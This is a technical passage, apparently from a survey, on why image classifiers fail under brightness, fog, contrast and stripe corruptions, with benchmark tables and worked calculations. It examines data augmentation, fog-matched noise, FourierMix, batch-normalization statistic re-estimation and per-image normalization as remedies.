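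If the image is brightened by a step b, the threshold removes the change while b is below 0.5. Once b exceeds 0.5, the entire background becomes white and the digit disappears. The later layers then receive the same blank image for every digit, so accuracy falls to chance, as it did for one of Mu and Gilmer's networks.

A threshold responds to the size of the change at each pixel, not to its spatial frequency. It removes faint noise and faint brightening equally well, but lets through the fully black and white pixels of impulse noise. If the classifier uses a threshold, its failure on brightness would show that the change in brightness was too large for the threshold, and would not be evidence that it relies on low frequencies. The two-feature model wrongly predicts that noise training should make the classifier less sensitive to a grey background, because a background pixel that is black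 in every training image has μ = 0, and noise training would reduce its weight to zero.

One could test the account by gradually increasing the brightness step. A thresholding network should keep nearly all its accuracy up to a critical step and then lose it abruptly, while a network that merely relies on low frequencies should lose accuracy more smoothly. Mu and Gilmer's benchmark uses a single severity, so it can't distinguish the two.

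A hard threshold at mid-grey would destroy most photographs, since their pixels take values across the whole range. A noise-trained network could instead learn a softer form, disregarding variations too faint to tell apart from noise. Contrast loss would push real detail below that level, but brightening would leave most of it intact. This fits Yin and colleagues' noise-trained network, which loses 37 points from its clean accuracy under reduced contrast and about 1 under brightening. It would also provide the nonlinear mechanism that the two-feature model lacks. None of these experiments tests it directly. Fading only the fine detail in a photograph might not settle the question, because a network that ignores high frequencies should lose little accuracy, and so should one that discards faint variation if the detail was already below its cutoff. A more telling test would fade only the broad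 patterns, at first keeping them stronger than the training noise. If accuracy holds until they reach the noise level, faintness is the better explanation.

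## Whether data augmentation supplies the missing robustness

Classifiers may fail on brightness, fog or stripe simply because their training images never vary in that way. Data augmentation adds variation by randomly altering training images while keeping their labels. A network trained on a corruption itself can usually label images correctly with or without that corruption. Training on similar alterations is less reliable, and in several experiments it lowered accuracy on the corruption they resembled.

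### Training on a corruption and on its relatives

Mu and Gilmer trained their plain convolutional network on clean digits, then continued training it on corrupted ones. Some runs used only the corruption being tested, some used all 31 candidates for the benchmark, and some used all the candidates except the one being tested.

| Accuracy (%) | Clean digits only | The other 30 corruptions | All 31 | The tested corruption only |
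|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Brightness** | 97.3 | 95.0 | 97.8 | 99.3 |
| **Fog** | 91.7 | 96.6 | 96.4 | 99.3 |
| **Stripe** | 91.5 | 75.4 | 98.2 | 99.3 |
| Scale | 96.0 | 85.4 | 97.5 | 99.4 |
| Translate | 56.3 | 87.4 | 96.9 | 99.1 |
| Canny edges | 67.2 | 74.0 | 95.7 | 99.1 |
| Mean of 15 | 90.7 | 92.2 | 97.5 | 99.1 |

After training on brightness, fog or stripe alone, the network classifies images with that corruption about as well as clean digits. When trained on the full set of corruptions, it scores at least 96% on each of these three. This network's architecture therefore doesn't prevent it from learning them. However, the network already did fairly well on all three without this training, and Mu and Gilmer did not repeat the experiment with the adversarially trained networks that failed on brightness.

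Training on the other 30 corruptions raises the mean by only about 1.5 points, and the translate corruption accounts for all of that increase. Without it, the mean of the remaining 14 falls from 93.1% to 92.5%.

Performance on fog improves by 5 points, and adding fog itself to the training mixture brings no further gain. Training on the other corruptions seems to provide most of the robustness that fog requires, probably because they include contrast loss, brightening, frost and snow. But the error rate on brightness almost doubles, from 2.7% to 5.0%, even though its training set includes nearly the same related corruptions.

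The 16-point fall on stripe is more surprising, because the other 30 corruptions include an inversion of the whole image. The training images therefore include both white digits on black and black digits on white, though never both in one picture. The network may have learned to determine the polarity once per image, perhaps from the total amount of white, and to interpret every stroke on that basis. Or it may have learned from the lines, dotted lines and zigzags in the training set to ignore bright marks that cross a digit, and so ignores the band along with the strokes inside it. Inverting only the left half of each digit would help separate these explanations, since it mixes the polarities without adding anything like a line. Part of the fall may also be chance, given how much stripe scores varied between Faller and Martin's copies of one network.

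Yin and colleagues ran a similar experiment on CIFAR-10-C. They could generate 13 of the 15 corruptions during training, so they trained each network on 12 and tested it on the one left out, at the same severity.

| Accuracy (%) | Ordinary training | Training on the other corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3 | 95.5 |
| **Brightness** | 94.9 | 94.1 |
| **Fog** | 90.0 | 90.6 |
| **Contrast** | 82.3 | 90.2 |
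| Gaussian blur | 72.7 | 94.5 |
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 93.4 |
| Impulse noise | 54.3 | 90.2 |

The network recovers 90% of the accuracy lost to shot noise, 56% of that lost to contrast, and only 10% of that lost to fog. Brightness had caused little loss to recover. These differences don't necessarily mean that robustness to low-frequency corruptions is harder to transfer, because the benchmark contains several kinds of noise and several kinds of blur, so a network tested on one of them has usually trained on a very similar one. The corruptions most similar to fog in the training set were brightness and contrast, and neither adds a cloud to the image.

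### Noise with the spectrum of fog

A training corruption can match fog's average spectrum exactly and still make a network worse at fog. Yin and colleagues demonstrated this with the fog noise that they had constructed, which is the sum

Σ ε(u, v) · σ(u, v) · U(u, v)

over all frequencies. Here U(u, v) is a ripple with an L2 norm of 1, σ(u, v) is the typical strength of fog's difference at that frequency, and ε(u, v) is a random number from the standard normal distribution. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 images with this noise added, then tested it on real fog, meaning the benchmark's fog corruption.

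| Fog severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (%) | 96.1 | 94.8 | 94.0 | 90.7 | 74.3 |
| Training on fog noise (%) | 90.9 | 87.3 | 81.2 | 71.8 | 46.3 |

The accuracy loss grows from 5 points at the mildest severity to 28 at the worst, so it is more than a constant drop in the network's overall accuracy. Yet the training worked as intended against additive noise, making the network more robust to low-frequency ripples.

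Fog noise has the same average spectrum as fog but not the same phases, which are the positions of the ripples' crests. Fog's ripples line up to form a cloud whose brightness is never negative, whereas the ripples in fog noise have independent random phases and darken a region as often as they brighten it. Fog also pulls every picture's average intensity towards the cloud's, brightening dark pictures and darkening bright ones, while fog noise shifts the average up or down regardless of the picture.

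The loss of contrast may matter most. At severity 4 in YAMLE's version, fog averages the picture X with the cloud P, so the foggy picture differs from the clean one by (P − X)/2. At frequencies too high for the cloud to contain much energy, the difference is roughly −X/2, so fog halves the strength of the picture's detail but leaves its shape intact. Matched noise instead keeps the detail at full strength and adds a random pattern about half as strong. A network trained on this noise might learn to rely less on the fine detail that remains usable in fog, which would explain why the training makes fog harder.

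Yin and colleagues offer a different explanation. Natural images have most of their energy at low frequencies, so a model can learn to ignore high-frequency information more easily than low-frequency information. Training with high-frequency noise makes the model rely less on information that it can classify well without. But low-frequency noise corrupts information that is needed for classification, so a model that relies less on it classifies less accurately. As support, they note that accuracy falls faster when they remove low frequencies from the input than when they remove high ones.

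The asymmetry explains why low-frequency noise might reduce accuracy in general, and the 5-point loss under the mildest fog is consistent with that. But the asymmetry doesn't explain why the loss grows so steeply with severity, unless fog makes the network depend more on information it has learned not to use. Training on noise that matches the cloud but not the fading would test the two explanations. If low-frequency noise is harmful in itself, accuracy on fog should still fall.

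### Changing contrast and intensity directly

In *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models*, Saikia, Schmid and Brox (2021) attribute the failure to the kind of perturbation used. Random changes to low-frequency components destroy the statistics of natural images. A change in contrast is also mostly low-frequency, but the image still looks natural. When they fine-tuned a network on contrast changes, it improved on fog, frost and brightness as well as on contrast, with no loss on clean images.

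Results with AutoAugment support the same conclusion. AutoAugment is a learned mixture of image operations, chosen to maximize accuracy on clean images. Yin and colleagues trained networks with it after removing the brightness and contrast operations, because both appear in the benchmark.

| Accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, AutoAugment | ImageNet, ordinary | ImageNet, AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
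| Clean | 96.3 | 96.9 | 76.2 | 77.3 |
| **Brightness** | 94.9 | 96.4 | 69.8 | 74.1 |
| **Fog** | 90.0 | 94.6 | 57.2 | 65.3 |
| **Contrast** | 82.3 | 95.3 | 44.5 | 56.6 |
| Mean of corruptions tested | 77.3 | 86.1 | 50.9 | 58.8 |

On CIFAR-10, reducing contrast now lowers accuracy by less than 2 points instead of 14. The network also does better on fog than the one that trained on 12 other corruptions. Accuracy on shot noise rose from 67.7% to 78.3%, although the frequency trade-off would suggest a drop. Of the 15 CIFAR-10 corruptions, accuracy fell only on pixelation. Low-frequency robustness is therefore attainable with an ordinary architecture and training objective.

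AutoAugment's remaining operations still include some that change contrast. Autocontrast stretches a picture's intensities to fill the whole range, and equalize spreads them evenly over it. A network that sees the original and the stretched version with the same label learns that contrast doesn't affect the label. Handling contrast loss requires the same invariance, but to lowered contrast instead of raised contrast.

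Saikia and colleagues combined two networks, one for high-frequency corruptions and one for low-frequency corruptions. Both began with AugMix and DeepAugment. AugMix applies random chains of operations to several copies of a picture, blends the results with the original, and penalizes the network if its predictions for the versions differ. DeepAugment distorts pictures by passing them through an image-processing network with randomly altered weights.

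For the high-frequency expert, they added a penalty on the total variation of each feature map F in the first layer,

Σ |F(i, j+1) − F(i, j)| + |F(i+1, j) − F(i, j)|

which is large when neighbouring activations differ. The penalty encourages smooth maps that respond less to pixel noise. It also raised errors on clean images and low-frequency corruptions. They then fine-tuned this network on Gaussian noise and blur. They fine-tuned the low-frequency expert on contrast changes alone, and averaged the two networks' predicted probabilities.

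The fair comparison is with two ordinary AugMix and DeepAugment networks averaged in the same way. The figures below are errors on ImageNet-C as a percentage of AlexNet's error.

| Relative error | Ordinary network | Two similar networks | Two experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Brightness** | 57 | 50 | 47 |
| **Fog** | 66 | 53 | 53 |
| **Contrast** | 71 | 46 | 35 |
| **Frost** | 75 | 55 | 50 |
| **Snow** | 78 | 57 | 57 |
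| Motion blur | 78 | 49 | 56 |
| Mean of 15 | 76.7 | 51.9 | 47.9 |

The largest low-frequency gain is on contrast, the corruption that the low-frequency expert was trained on. Performance on fog and snow doesn't improve. The expert alone may well have improved on fog, as in the smaller experiment, but lost that gain when averaged with a model that is weaker on low frequencies.

Assigning opposite biases to two networks also helps less than one would expect from the design. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, two networks both trained on noise, blur and contrast had a mean corruption error of 29.0%. Dividing those augmentations between them lowered it to 28.4%, and adding the total-variation penalty lowered it further to 25.9%.

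Photographs of real weather test robustness without relying on the benchmark's simulated fog. On objects cropped from traffic photographs taken in fog, the error rate was 17.7% for the two experts, 19.0% for the two similar networks and 26.3% for a network with standard augmentation. When Saikia and colleagues used the networks to locate objects in whole scenes, the experts' average precision in fog was 24.9, slightly below the similar pair's 25.4. Most of the benefit in real fog came from AugMix and DeepAugment, which both pairs used.

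Contrastive learning, a form of self-supervised learning, provides evidence from larger pretrained models. It trains a network, without labels, to produce similar representations for two altered versions of each picture. The alterations usually include colour jitter, which randomly changes brightness, contrast, saturation and hue, so the training directly rewards insensitivity to intensity.

*Is Self-Supervised Learning More Robust Than Supervised Learning?* (2022) tests this insensitivity with gamma distortion, which the usual augmentations do not include. Gamma distortion raises each pixel intensity, on a scale from 0 to 1, to the power γ. With γ = 0.2, a dark pixel at 0.1 rises to 0.63, while pure black and pure white do not change. The networks below are vision transformers pretrained on ImageNet and then frozen. Each test image gets its label from the training images with the most similar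 representations.

| Relative loss of accuracy at γ = 0.2 (%) | STL-10 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO (self-supervised, jitter) | 0.6 | 4.0 | 9.7 |
| MoCo-v3 (self-supervised, jitter) | 0.8 | 4.4 | 11.0 |
| DeiT (supervised) | 1.1 | 4.9 | 11.8 |
| ViT (supervised) | 7.2 | 24.2 | 39.0 |
| MAE (self-supervised, reconstruction) | 7.9 | 7.9 | 11.1 |

Augmentation is a plausible explanation for these results. The division between supervised and self-supervised training doesn't explain them, because the supervised DeiT is almost as robust as the two contrastive models. DeiT's standard recipe includes RandAugment, which changes brightness and contrast, while MAE, which learns by filling in missing patches, normally trains with little more than cropping and flipping. But on CIFAR-100 MAE loses barely more than MoCo-v3, which trains with color jitter, and the five models differ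 in many ways besides augmentation. Training one of them with and without jitter would isolate the effect of jitter.

The paper also considers how widely a network spreads its representations. Contrastive learning tends to preserve differences between pictures of the same class, while supervised training reduces them. Training a supervised network with an added loss term that rewards spread raised its accuracy at γ = 5, a strong darkening, from 72.9% to 74.5%. The gain is small compared with the gap between ViT and DeiT.

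### Perturbing an image's own frequencies

Fog noise adds the same typical pattern to every picture. FourierMix, the augmentation that Sun and colleagues designed for randomized smoothing, instead changes each frequency already in a picture in proportion to its strength.

1. Compute the picture's Fourier transform, and separate the strength of each ripple from its phase.
2. Multiply every strength by a random factor between 1 − s and 1 + s, where s sets the severity.
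3. Add a small random amount to every phase, with a limit that keeps the content recognizable.
4. Transform the result back into a picture, and blend it with a randomly rotated, shifted or sheared copy of the original.
5. Repeat these steps several times, average the results with random weights, and blend the average with the original picture.

The multiplication changes low frequencies the most, because photographs have most of their energy there, whereas Gaussian noise adds the same amount at every frequency. Sun and colleagues combine the augmentation with a two-level consistency loss. One level penalizes differing predictions for noisy copies of the same version of a picture, and the other penalizes differing predictions between versions.

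| Average certified radius, CIFAR-10-C | Low frequency | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.301 | 0.353 | 0.435 |
| Gaussian noise with consistency loss | 0.346 | 0.451 | 0.520 |
| AugMix with two-level loss | 0.369 | 0.444 | 0.497 |
| FourierMix without consistency loss | 0.326 | 0.386 | 0.453 |
| FourierMix with two-level loss | 0.384 | 0.473 | 0.521 |

FourierMix with the two-level loss raises the low-frequency radius by 28%. A consistency loss on Gaussian noise alone, with no new kind of image, achieves more than half of that gain. FourierMix also raises the high-frequency radius by a similar amount, so the gap between the two groups stays at about 0.13. On ImageNet, FourierMix with a single-level consistency loss raises the low-frequency radius from 0.155 to 0.242, but the comparable version of AugMix reaches 0.238, and the gap to high frequencies widens. Sun and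 colleagues describe closing that gap as an open problem.

Soklaski, Yee and Tsiligkaridis (2022), in *Fourier-Based Augmentations for Improved Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration*, introduce Fourier-basis augmentation, which adds one ripple at a time as an extra operation within AugMix. They first choose the ripple's frequency, with every frequency equally likely, because choosing evenly among all possible ripples would favour the more numerous high-frequency ones. They then choose its direction, phase and strength and add it to each colour channel, and AugMix combines the result with its other operations. The ripple's L2 norm is at most 2, so on a 32×32 image it changes each pixel by up to about 0.09.

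The new training method works well against ripples. For test ripples with a norm of 2, CIFAR-10 error averaged over all frequencies falls from 28% with AugMix to 9% with the new method. For the most damaging single ripple, error falls from 83% to 15%. Mean error on CIFAR-10-C falls less, from 10.9% to 9.9%.

Most of that improvement comes from noise and digital corruptions. At the highest severity on CIFAR-100-C, the new method does worse than AugMix on contrast, even though it resists ripples of every frequency, including the lowest. This agrees with the fog-noise experiment. Adding ripples never makes the picture fainter, and it may teach a network to ignore faint patterns, which are all that severe contrast loss leaves. Soklaski and colleagues leave open whether robustness to ripples reliably predicts robustness to corruptions composed of them, and both experiments suggest that it doesn't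 for contrast and fog.

### Generalization and overlap with the test

An augmentation can raise a benchmark score by teaching something general or by resembling the benchmark. Wang and colleagues recommend keeping the tested corruptions out of training, but this does little to rule out the second explanation if a near-equivalent remains, as autocontrast does in Yin and colleagues' version of AutoAugment.

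In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) measured how closely training augmentations resemble test corruptions. They represented image transformations as points in a feature space and computed how near an augmentation's closest samples come to each corruption. Networks did better on corruptions that had a close match among their training augmentations. These matches need not be frequent, since sampling similar augmentations more often brought only minor improvements. A broad scheme such as AutoAugment can therefore overlap with many test corruptions, even if few of its samples fall near any one of them.

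Recent augmentation methods showed considerably smaller gains on a second benchmark, whose corruptions were selected to look unlike those in ImageNet-C. A method that had learned to tolerate corruption in general should do well on both. The CIFAR-10 version of the second benchmark includes checkerboards, sparkles, ripples, lines and brown noise, which is strongest at low frequencies.

Sun and colleagues used the second benchmark to compare smoothed classifiers. Adding AutoAugment to Gaussian noise raised the mean certified radius on CIFAR-10-C from 0.363 to 0.372 but lowered it on the dissimilar corruptions from 0.314 to 0.304. They attribute the drop to overfitting, though differences of about 0.01 are weak evidence without repeated training runs. The evidence for generalization is stronger for FourierMix with the two-level loss, which raised the radius by 27% on the standard corruptions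 and by 33% on the dissimilar ones.

Sun and colleagues also built 192 test sets of noise centred on different frequencies, and FourierMix again beat AugMix on them. That result is weaker evidence about fog, because the noise adds patterns to a picture without fading it.

Training on operations that resemble the test corruptions doesn't always help, either. Soklaski and colleagues added four such operations to AugMix: changes in brightness, colour, contrast and sharpness. Mean error stayed at 10.9% on CIFAR-10-C and fell from 36.3% to 35.5% on CIFAR-100-C. The standard AugMix operations may already have provided the same benefit, or the additions may have helped on too few corruptions to change the average much.

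Whether an augmentation resembles a corruption depends heavily on the measure of similarity, as the fog-noise and stripe experiments show. Fog noise matches fog's average spectrum as closely as possible, and whole-image inversion applies to every pixel the operation that stripe applies to some, yet neither prepares a network for the corruption it resembles. A gain limited to the augmented corruption, like most of the low-frequency gain of Saikia and colleagues' experts, suggests overlap between the training and test corruptions. The improvement on fog and frost from their contrast training is better evidence of generalization, as is the jittered models' tolerance of gamma distortion, although gamma distortion is closely related to brightening.

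Augmentation remains the dominant approach to corruption robustness, according to *Suppress and Diversify* (2026). FastDINOv2, one of the newer methods, made small gains on fog and contrast by adding noise to patches of the image. Li and colleagues found images resembling many of the standard corruptions in the training data of models trained on web images, which makes it harder to tell whether these models generalize to new corruptions or have seen similar ones in training.

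Yin and colleagues doubted that augmentation alone would be enough, and called for architectures and loss functions that help networks extrapolate. *Suppress and Diversify* gives a reason to study the network's layers as well, because it finds that under both Gaussian noise and fog, features robust to the corruption become scarcer in deeper layers. Some of the information that survives in the early layers may therefore be lost before classification.

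## What an intensity shift does inside a network

A digit's shape stays readable after a moderate brightness step, so a network that misclassifies brightened digits loses information about the shape somewhere between the pixels and the label. The step's effect on the first layer is simple enough to calculate by hand.

### A brightness step through one layer

A convolution slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image. At each position it multiplies the pixels under the grid by the weights and adds up the results, which gives one feature value z. If every pixel rises by b, z rises by S·b, where S is the sum of the filter's weights. Batch normalization then computes

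γ · (z − m)/s + β

where m and s are the feature's mean and standard deviation on the training images, and γ and β are learned constants. Since m and s stay fixed after training, the fraction moves by S·b/s. With S = 2, b = 0.5 and s = 0.2, that is five standard deviations.

Most networks then apply a rectifier (ReLU), which replaces negative values with zero. A feature that has risen by five standard deviations stays positive nearly everywhere, so the digit's pattern is preserved with a large constant added to it. If S is −2 instead, the feature falls by five standard deviations, and the pattern is lost because the rectifier outputs zero almost everywhere.

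Five standard deviations would be a large shift for a first layer on digits. On a digit with 100 white pixels out of 784, the pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.33. A filter that doubles one pixel has S = 2 and s = 0.67, so a step of 0.5 moves its background values by 1.5 standard deviations. But shifts can build up in later layers. Suppose 16 features vary independently on clean digits and all rise by 1.5 standard deviations. Their average has a quarter of the standard deviation of each feature, so it rises by six of its own standard deviations. Real features are correlated, which makes the build-up smaller.

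Independent pixel noise of the same norm has a weaker effect than a brightness shift. A 3×3 filter with nine equal weights that sum to S = 2 turns pixel noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 into feature noise with a standard deviation of 0.33, while a brightness shift of 0.5 changes the same feature by 1. The noise also varies from place to place, so later layers can average much of it away.

Adding the same value to every input of a filter whose weights sum to zero, such as an edge detector, does not change its output. Brightening a real digit does change the output, for two reasons. The first is that white pixels cannot get brighter. A 3×3 filter with −1 in its left column, 0 in the middle and 1 on the right gives 3 on the left edge of a vertical white stroke. After brightening by 0.5, the background is grey but the stroke is still white, so the same edge gives only 1.5. The second reason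 is padding. Many networks surround the picture with black pixels so that the filter can be applied at the border. After brightening, the filter also gives 1.5 along the left border, so the picture has false edges around it as strong as the digit's own. Padding affects 108 of the 784 positions.

### A stripe through the same layer

Inside the stripe, the black background becomes white, a step of 1. The output of the filter with S = 2 and s = 0.2 therefore shifts by ten standard deviations there and does not change outside the stripe. A stripe 8 pixels wide covers 29% of the image.

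The edge detector does not protect against stripe. It responds at full strength, 3 or −3, along both sides of the band from top to bottom. Inside the band, inversion replaces X with 1 − X, which only reverses the sign of z for a zero-sum filter. The rectifier then removes the responses that marked the left edges of strokes and lets through new responses at the right edges. A network can therefore be insensitive to brightening and still fail on stripe, as the ABS model does.

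### Two plain networks with opposite results

Mu and Gilmer's plain network misclassified 2.7% of the brightened digits in MNIST-C. Jeong and colleagues' cross-entropy network, also trained without a robust objective, misclassified 88.7%. The second network uses batch normalization, so its stored statistics are an obvious possible cause.

Stored statistics can't be the whole explanation, because after training they only multiply each feature by a constant and add another. Folding both constants into the convolution's weights would give a network without batch normalization that makes exactly the same mistakes. Any effect of normalization must therefore come through the weights that training finds. During training, m and s come from the current batch of images, so a shift common to the whole batch cancels out. Training then doesn't penalize filters with a large S/s, although training on clean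 MNIST does little to discourage them in other networks either.

The two networks also differ in other ways. Jeong and colleagues trained their four-layer network for 100,000 updates with random translation. Mu and Gilmer link to their model's code but don't describe the model. The gap in accuracy also appears on glass blur, which shuffles nearby pixels; the errors were 60.3% and 6.0%. Blur doesn't raise the average intensity, but it weakens edge responses, so stored standard deviations could still be too large for blurred digits.

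Results from other networks count against a simple link between batch normalization and brightness failures. On the ImageNet-style digit corruptions in *RECAP*, brightness added as many errors for ResNet-18 as for AlexNet, although ResNet-18 normally has batch normalization and AlexNet does not. To settle the question, researchers would need to train one architecture with and without batch normalization, using several random seeds, and test both versions on brightened digits.

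### Any change to the black background

The digit failures may instead occur whenever a corruption changes the black background, whatever its spatial frequency. Brightness, fog and stripe all change it, but so does impulse noise, which turns scattered black pixels white. Shot noise leaves black pixels black because it simulates the random arrival of light, so its size grows with the pixel's intensity.

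This explains why Mu and Gilmer's adversarially trained networks and the cross-entropy network of Jeong and colleagues coped with shot noise but not with impulse noise. Frequency cannot explain the difference, since both kinds of noise are high-frequency. Like shot noise, rotating, scaling, shearing or shifting a digit leaves the background black, and the network of Jeong and colleagues had an error below 5% on each of these changes.

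However, "any change" is too strong. The dotted-line corruption adds marks to the background, but the same network's error was only 5.6%. Glass blur and motion blur caused errors of 60% and 47%, though they change little beyond the area around the strokes. The nuisance-extended objective also helped with impulse noise but not with brightness.

The hypothesis holds up better if the size of the intensity shift matters. If impulse noise turns a share q of the black pixels white, the average feature value on the background rises by S·q. With q = 0.1 and the same S and s as before, the rise is one standard deviation, compared with five for brightening by 0.5. Impulse noise on a black background is therefore partly an intensity shift, with a share q of its energy at zero frequency, but a remedy might cope with this smaller shift and not the larger one.

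The errors could come from any change to the background or specifically from the shift in average intensity. Black backgrounds make these explanations hard to separate, because noise can only brighten a black pixel and so raises the average too. One could instead train a network on digits with a mid-grey background, where noise can leave the average unchanged, and compare the effect of that noise with a uniform intensity shift of equal norm. Both should cause errors if any change to the background is enough, but the uniform shift should cause many more if the change in average intensity is responsible.

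### Re-estimating the statistics on test images

If outdated statistics cause the errors, recomputing those statistics on corrupted images should reduce the errors. This needs no labels and doesn't change the network's weights.

Recomputing the normalization statistics on brightened black-and-white digits would almost completely undo the damage to the first layer. Brightening by b with clipping turns a pixel X, which is either 0 or 1, into b + (1 − b)X. A feature with clean value z becomes S·b + (1 − b)z, where S is the sum of the filter's weights. If every image in the batch is brightened by the same b, the feature's mean changes from m to S·b + (1 − b)m and its standard deviation from s to (1 − b)s. The normalized value is then (z − m)/s, the same as on the clean digit. Small errors remain at the padded border and at grey pixels on the edges of strokes.

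The same calculation gives a much worse result for the stripe, because one mean per feature cannot correct a shift in only part of the picture. On a plain background with an 8-pixel band, a filter with S = 2 gives 2 inside the band and 0 outside. Normalizing with the new statistics changes these values to 1.6 and −0.6, so they still differ by more than two standard deviations, and the reversed strokes are still reversed.

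Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020) tested re-estimation on photographs in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*. It lowered the mean corruption error of a 50-layer residual network on ImageNet-C from 76.7 to 62.2, and it improved all 25 pretrained architectures they tried, often by about 10 points. Nado, Padhy and colleagues (2020) independently reached 60.3 with the same kind of network in *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift*.

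The error of Schneider and colleagues' network fell on every one of the 15 corruptions. Their averages by category show where the gain lay.

| ImageNet-C error (%) | Stored statistics | Re-estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 73.3 | 58.4 |
| Blur | 64.9 | 55.7 |
| **Weather** (snow, frost, fog, brightness) | 53.9 | 43.8 |
| **Digital** (contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression) | 54.4 | 41.5 |

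Re-estimation removes 24% of the errors in the digital category, 20% in noise, 19% in weather and 14% in blur. It therefore doesn't help much more with broad changes than with fine ones. Re-estimation corrects the standard deviation as well as the mean, and noise inflates the standard deviation of many features, which helps explain this result. The categories also mix low-frequency corruptions with others, so the digital average could hide a large gain on contrast alone.

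Schneider and colleagues measured how far each feature had moved with a normalized distance between its old and new statistics. For a single feature, its square is

(1 − s′/s)² + ((m′ − m)/s)²

where m′ and s′ are the values on corrupted images. A uniform shift affects only the second term, and the five-standard-deviation example contributes 25. Averaged over layers, the distance rose with the error rate, especially within one category of corruption. The largest shifts were in early and late layers that reduce the picture's resolution. Schneider and colleagues suggest that the early ones reflect superficial changes such as brightness and contrast, and that the late ones reflect changes that simple corrections can't reach.

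Nado and colleagues found that the correction has to begin early in the network. On CIFAR-10-C, re-estimating the statistics of only the last normalization layer made the network perform worse than keeping all the stored statistics. However, a network built with a single normalization layer, just before the final classification, recovered most of the benefit.

Schneider and colleagues conclude that the features their networks rely on are still present in the corrupted images. The argument is sound for the errors that re-estimation removes, since re-estimation cannot teach a network new features. But about half of the corrupted photographs are still misclassified, and those errors may have a different cause.

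### Small batches and mixed corruptions

A few images give unreliable statistics. Schneider and colleagues therefore combine the test mean with the stored one,

m̄ = [N·m + n·m′] / (N + n)

and do the same for the variance. Here n is the number of test images and N is the weight of the stored statistics, expressed as a number of imaginary images. The table gives mean corruption error for the 50-layer network, which scores 76.7 without adaptation.

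| Test images in a batch | N = 1 | N = 16 | N = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 117.8 | 71.4 | 75.4 |
| 4 | 81.1 | 67.5 | 72.2 |
| 8 | 71.6 | 65.6 | 69.4 |
| 32 | 64.5 | 63.4 | 63.2 |
| 128 | 62.8 | 62.5 | 61.6 |
| 512 | 62.4 | 62.3 | 61.9 |

With one image and N = 1, the image's statistics and the stored ones get equal weight, and the network does worse than AlexNet. With N = 16, even a single image helps a little. But the mixture protects against unreliable estimates by leaving most of the shift in place. The formula keeps a share N/(N + n) of the difference in means, which at N = 16 is 94% for one image and 67% for eight. A shift of five standard deviations would shrink only to 4.7 or 3.3. The average gain on ImageNet-C is therefore a poor guide to how much adapting on one image would help with a badly brightened digit.

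Nado and colleagues found that 100 images are enough for most of the benefit. The network can also reuse statistics from one batch on later images with the same corruption with little loss of accuracy, so a camera in constant fog would need only an occasional update.

Mixed batches cause a different failure, in which the correction damages the clean images and only partly repairs the brightened ones. If half the images in a batch are 0.5 brighter and the rest are clean, then with S = 2 the batch mean rises by 0.5 and the standard deviation grows from 0.2 to 0.54. The brightened images are then 0.9 standard deviations too high and the clean ones 0.9 too low, while the pattern inside each image shrinks to 37% of its normal strength.

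When Schneider and colleagues shuffled all the corruptions and severities of ImageNet-C together, the benefit of re-estimating the statistics almost disappeared, with error falling from 61.1% to 60.9%. Nado and colleagues found that new statistics still gave better calibration than stored ones with up to 19 simultaneous corruptions. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy, so it can improve without the model getting more answers right.

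Re-estimation also depends on the balance of classes in a batch. If most of the images show the digit 1, the batch's average intensity is low because of the digit, not the lighting, but re-estimation removes this difference anyway. Schneider and colleagues therefore advise shuffling the test images to mix the classes.

Replacing the stored statistics lowers accuracy when they are already appropriate. Nado and colleagues' network dropped from 62.0% to 58.3% accuracy on ImageNet-v2, a newly collected test set of ordinary photographs.

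The benefit also vanishes with large-scale pretraining. For a 101-layer network trained on ImageNet alone, re-estimation lowered mean corruption error from 66.6 to 56.7. For the same architecture pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram images, the error barely changed, from 51.7 to 51.6, and for a larger version it rose from 45.7 to 47.3. Nado and colleagues found that re-estimation lowered accuracy in a network pretrained on 300 million images, and suggest that its training data already contained many patterns like the test corruptions. This supports the view that missing variation in the training data is an underlying cause of the errors, and that outdated statistics are one way it produces them.

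These results are from 2020 and apply to networks that store normalization statistics. Vision transformers normally use layer normalization, which computes its statistics separately for each image, so they have no stored statistics to replace.

### Correcting each image by itself

Per-image standardization subtracts each image's mean intensity and divides by its standard deviation before the first layer. It doesn't depend on other images in the batch, so it works even when the batch contains different corruptions. For a black-and-white digit, b + (1 − b)X and X have the same standardized image, so standardization removes brightness and contrast changes entirely. It does not remove fog's uneven cloud or the stripe corruption's band and reversed strokes.

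Instance normalization applies the same idea to every feature inside the network. On CIFAR-10-C, Nado and colleagues found that it greatly improved calibration but lowered accuracy. Accuracy may have dropped because a feature's average level over an image helps identify the object, and instance normalization erases that average.

Group normalization computes one mean and standard deviation over a group of features in a single image, so it removes only the part of a shift that those features share. If one feature has S = 2 and another has S = −2, a brightness step of 0.5 moves them by 1 and −1. Their joint mean doesn't change, so subtracting it removes none of the shift.

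Schneider and colleagues trained one 50-layer network with group normalization and another with Fixup, an initialization that makes normalization unnecessary. Their mean corruption errors were 72.4 and 72.0, slightly better than the 76.7 of a batch-normalized network using stored statistics and much worse than the 62.2 it reaches with re-estimated ones. Schneider and colleagues infer that batch normalization is not itself the cause of the vulnerability. Without it, the shift is still there but spread through the network's weights, where it is harder to correct. On shuffled corruptions, where re-estimation fails, these two networks were the most accurate, with errors of about 57%.

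Another option is a fixed front end modelled on the retina. A centre-surround filter subtracts the average of a pixel's surroundings from the pixel. Its weights sum to zero, so a uniform intensity shift has no effect away from the image border. The filter does not restore contrast lost to clipping, which halves the contrast at the edges of a digit brightened by 0.5.

Divisive normalization addresses that loss by dividing each response by the typical response nearby:

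z / (c + r)

where r is the root-mean-square of z in the neighbourhood and c is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose an edge gives z = 3 where r = 1, and c = 0.1. The output is 2.7. After brightening, z = 1.5 and r = 0.5, and the output is 2.5. The edge loses 8% of its strength instead of half.

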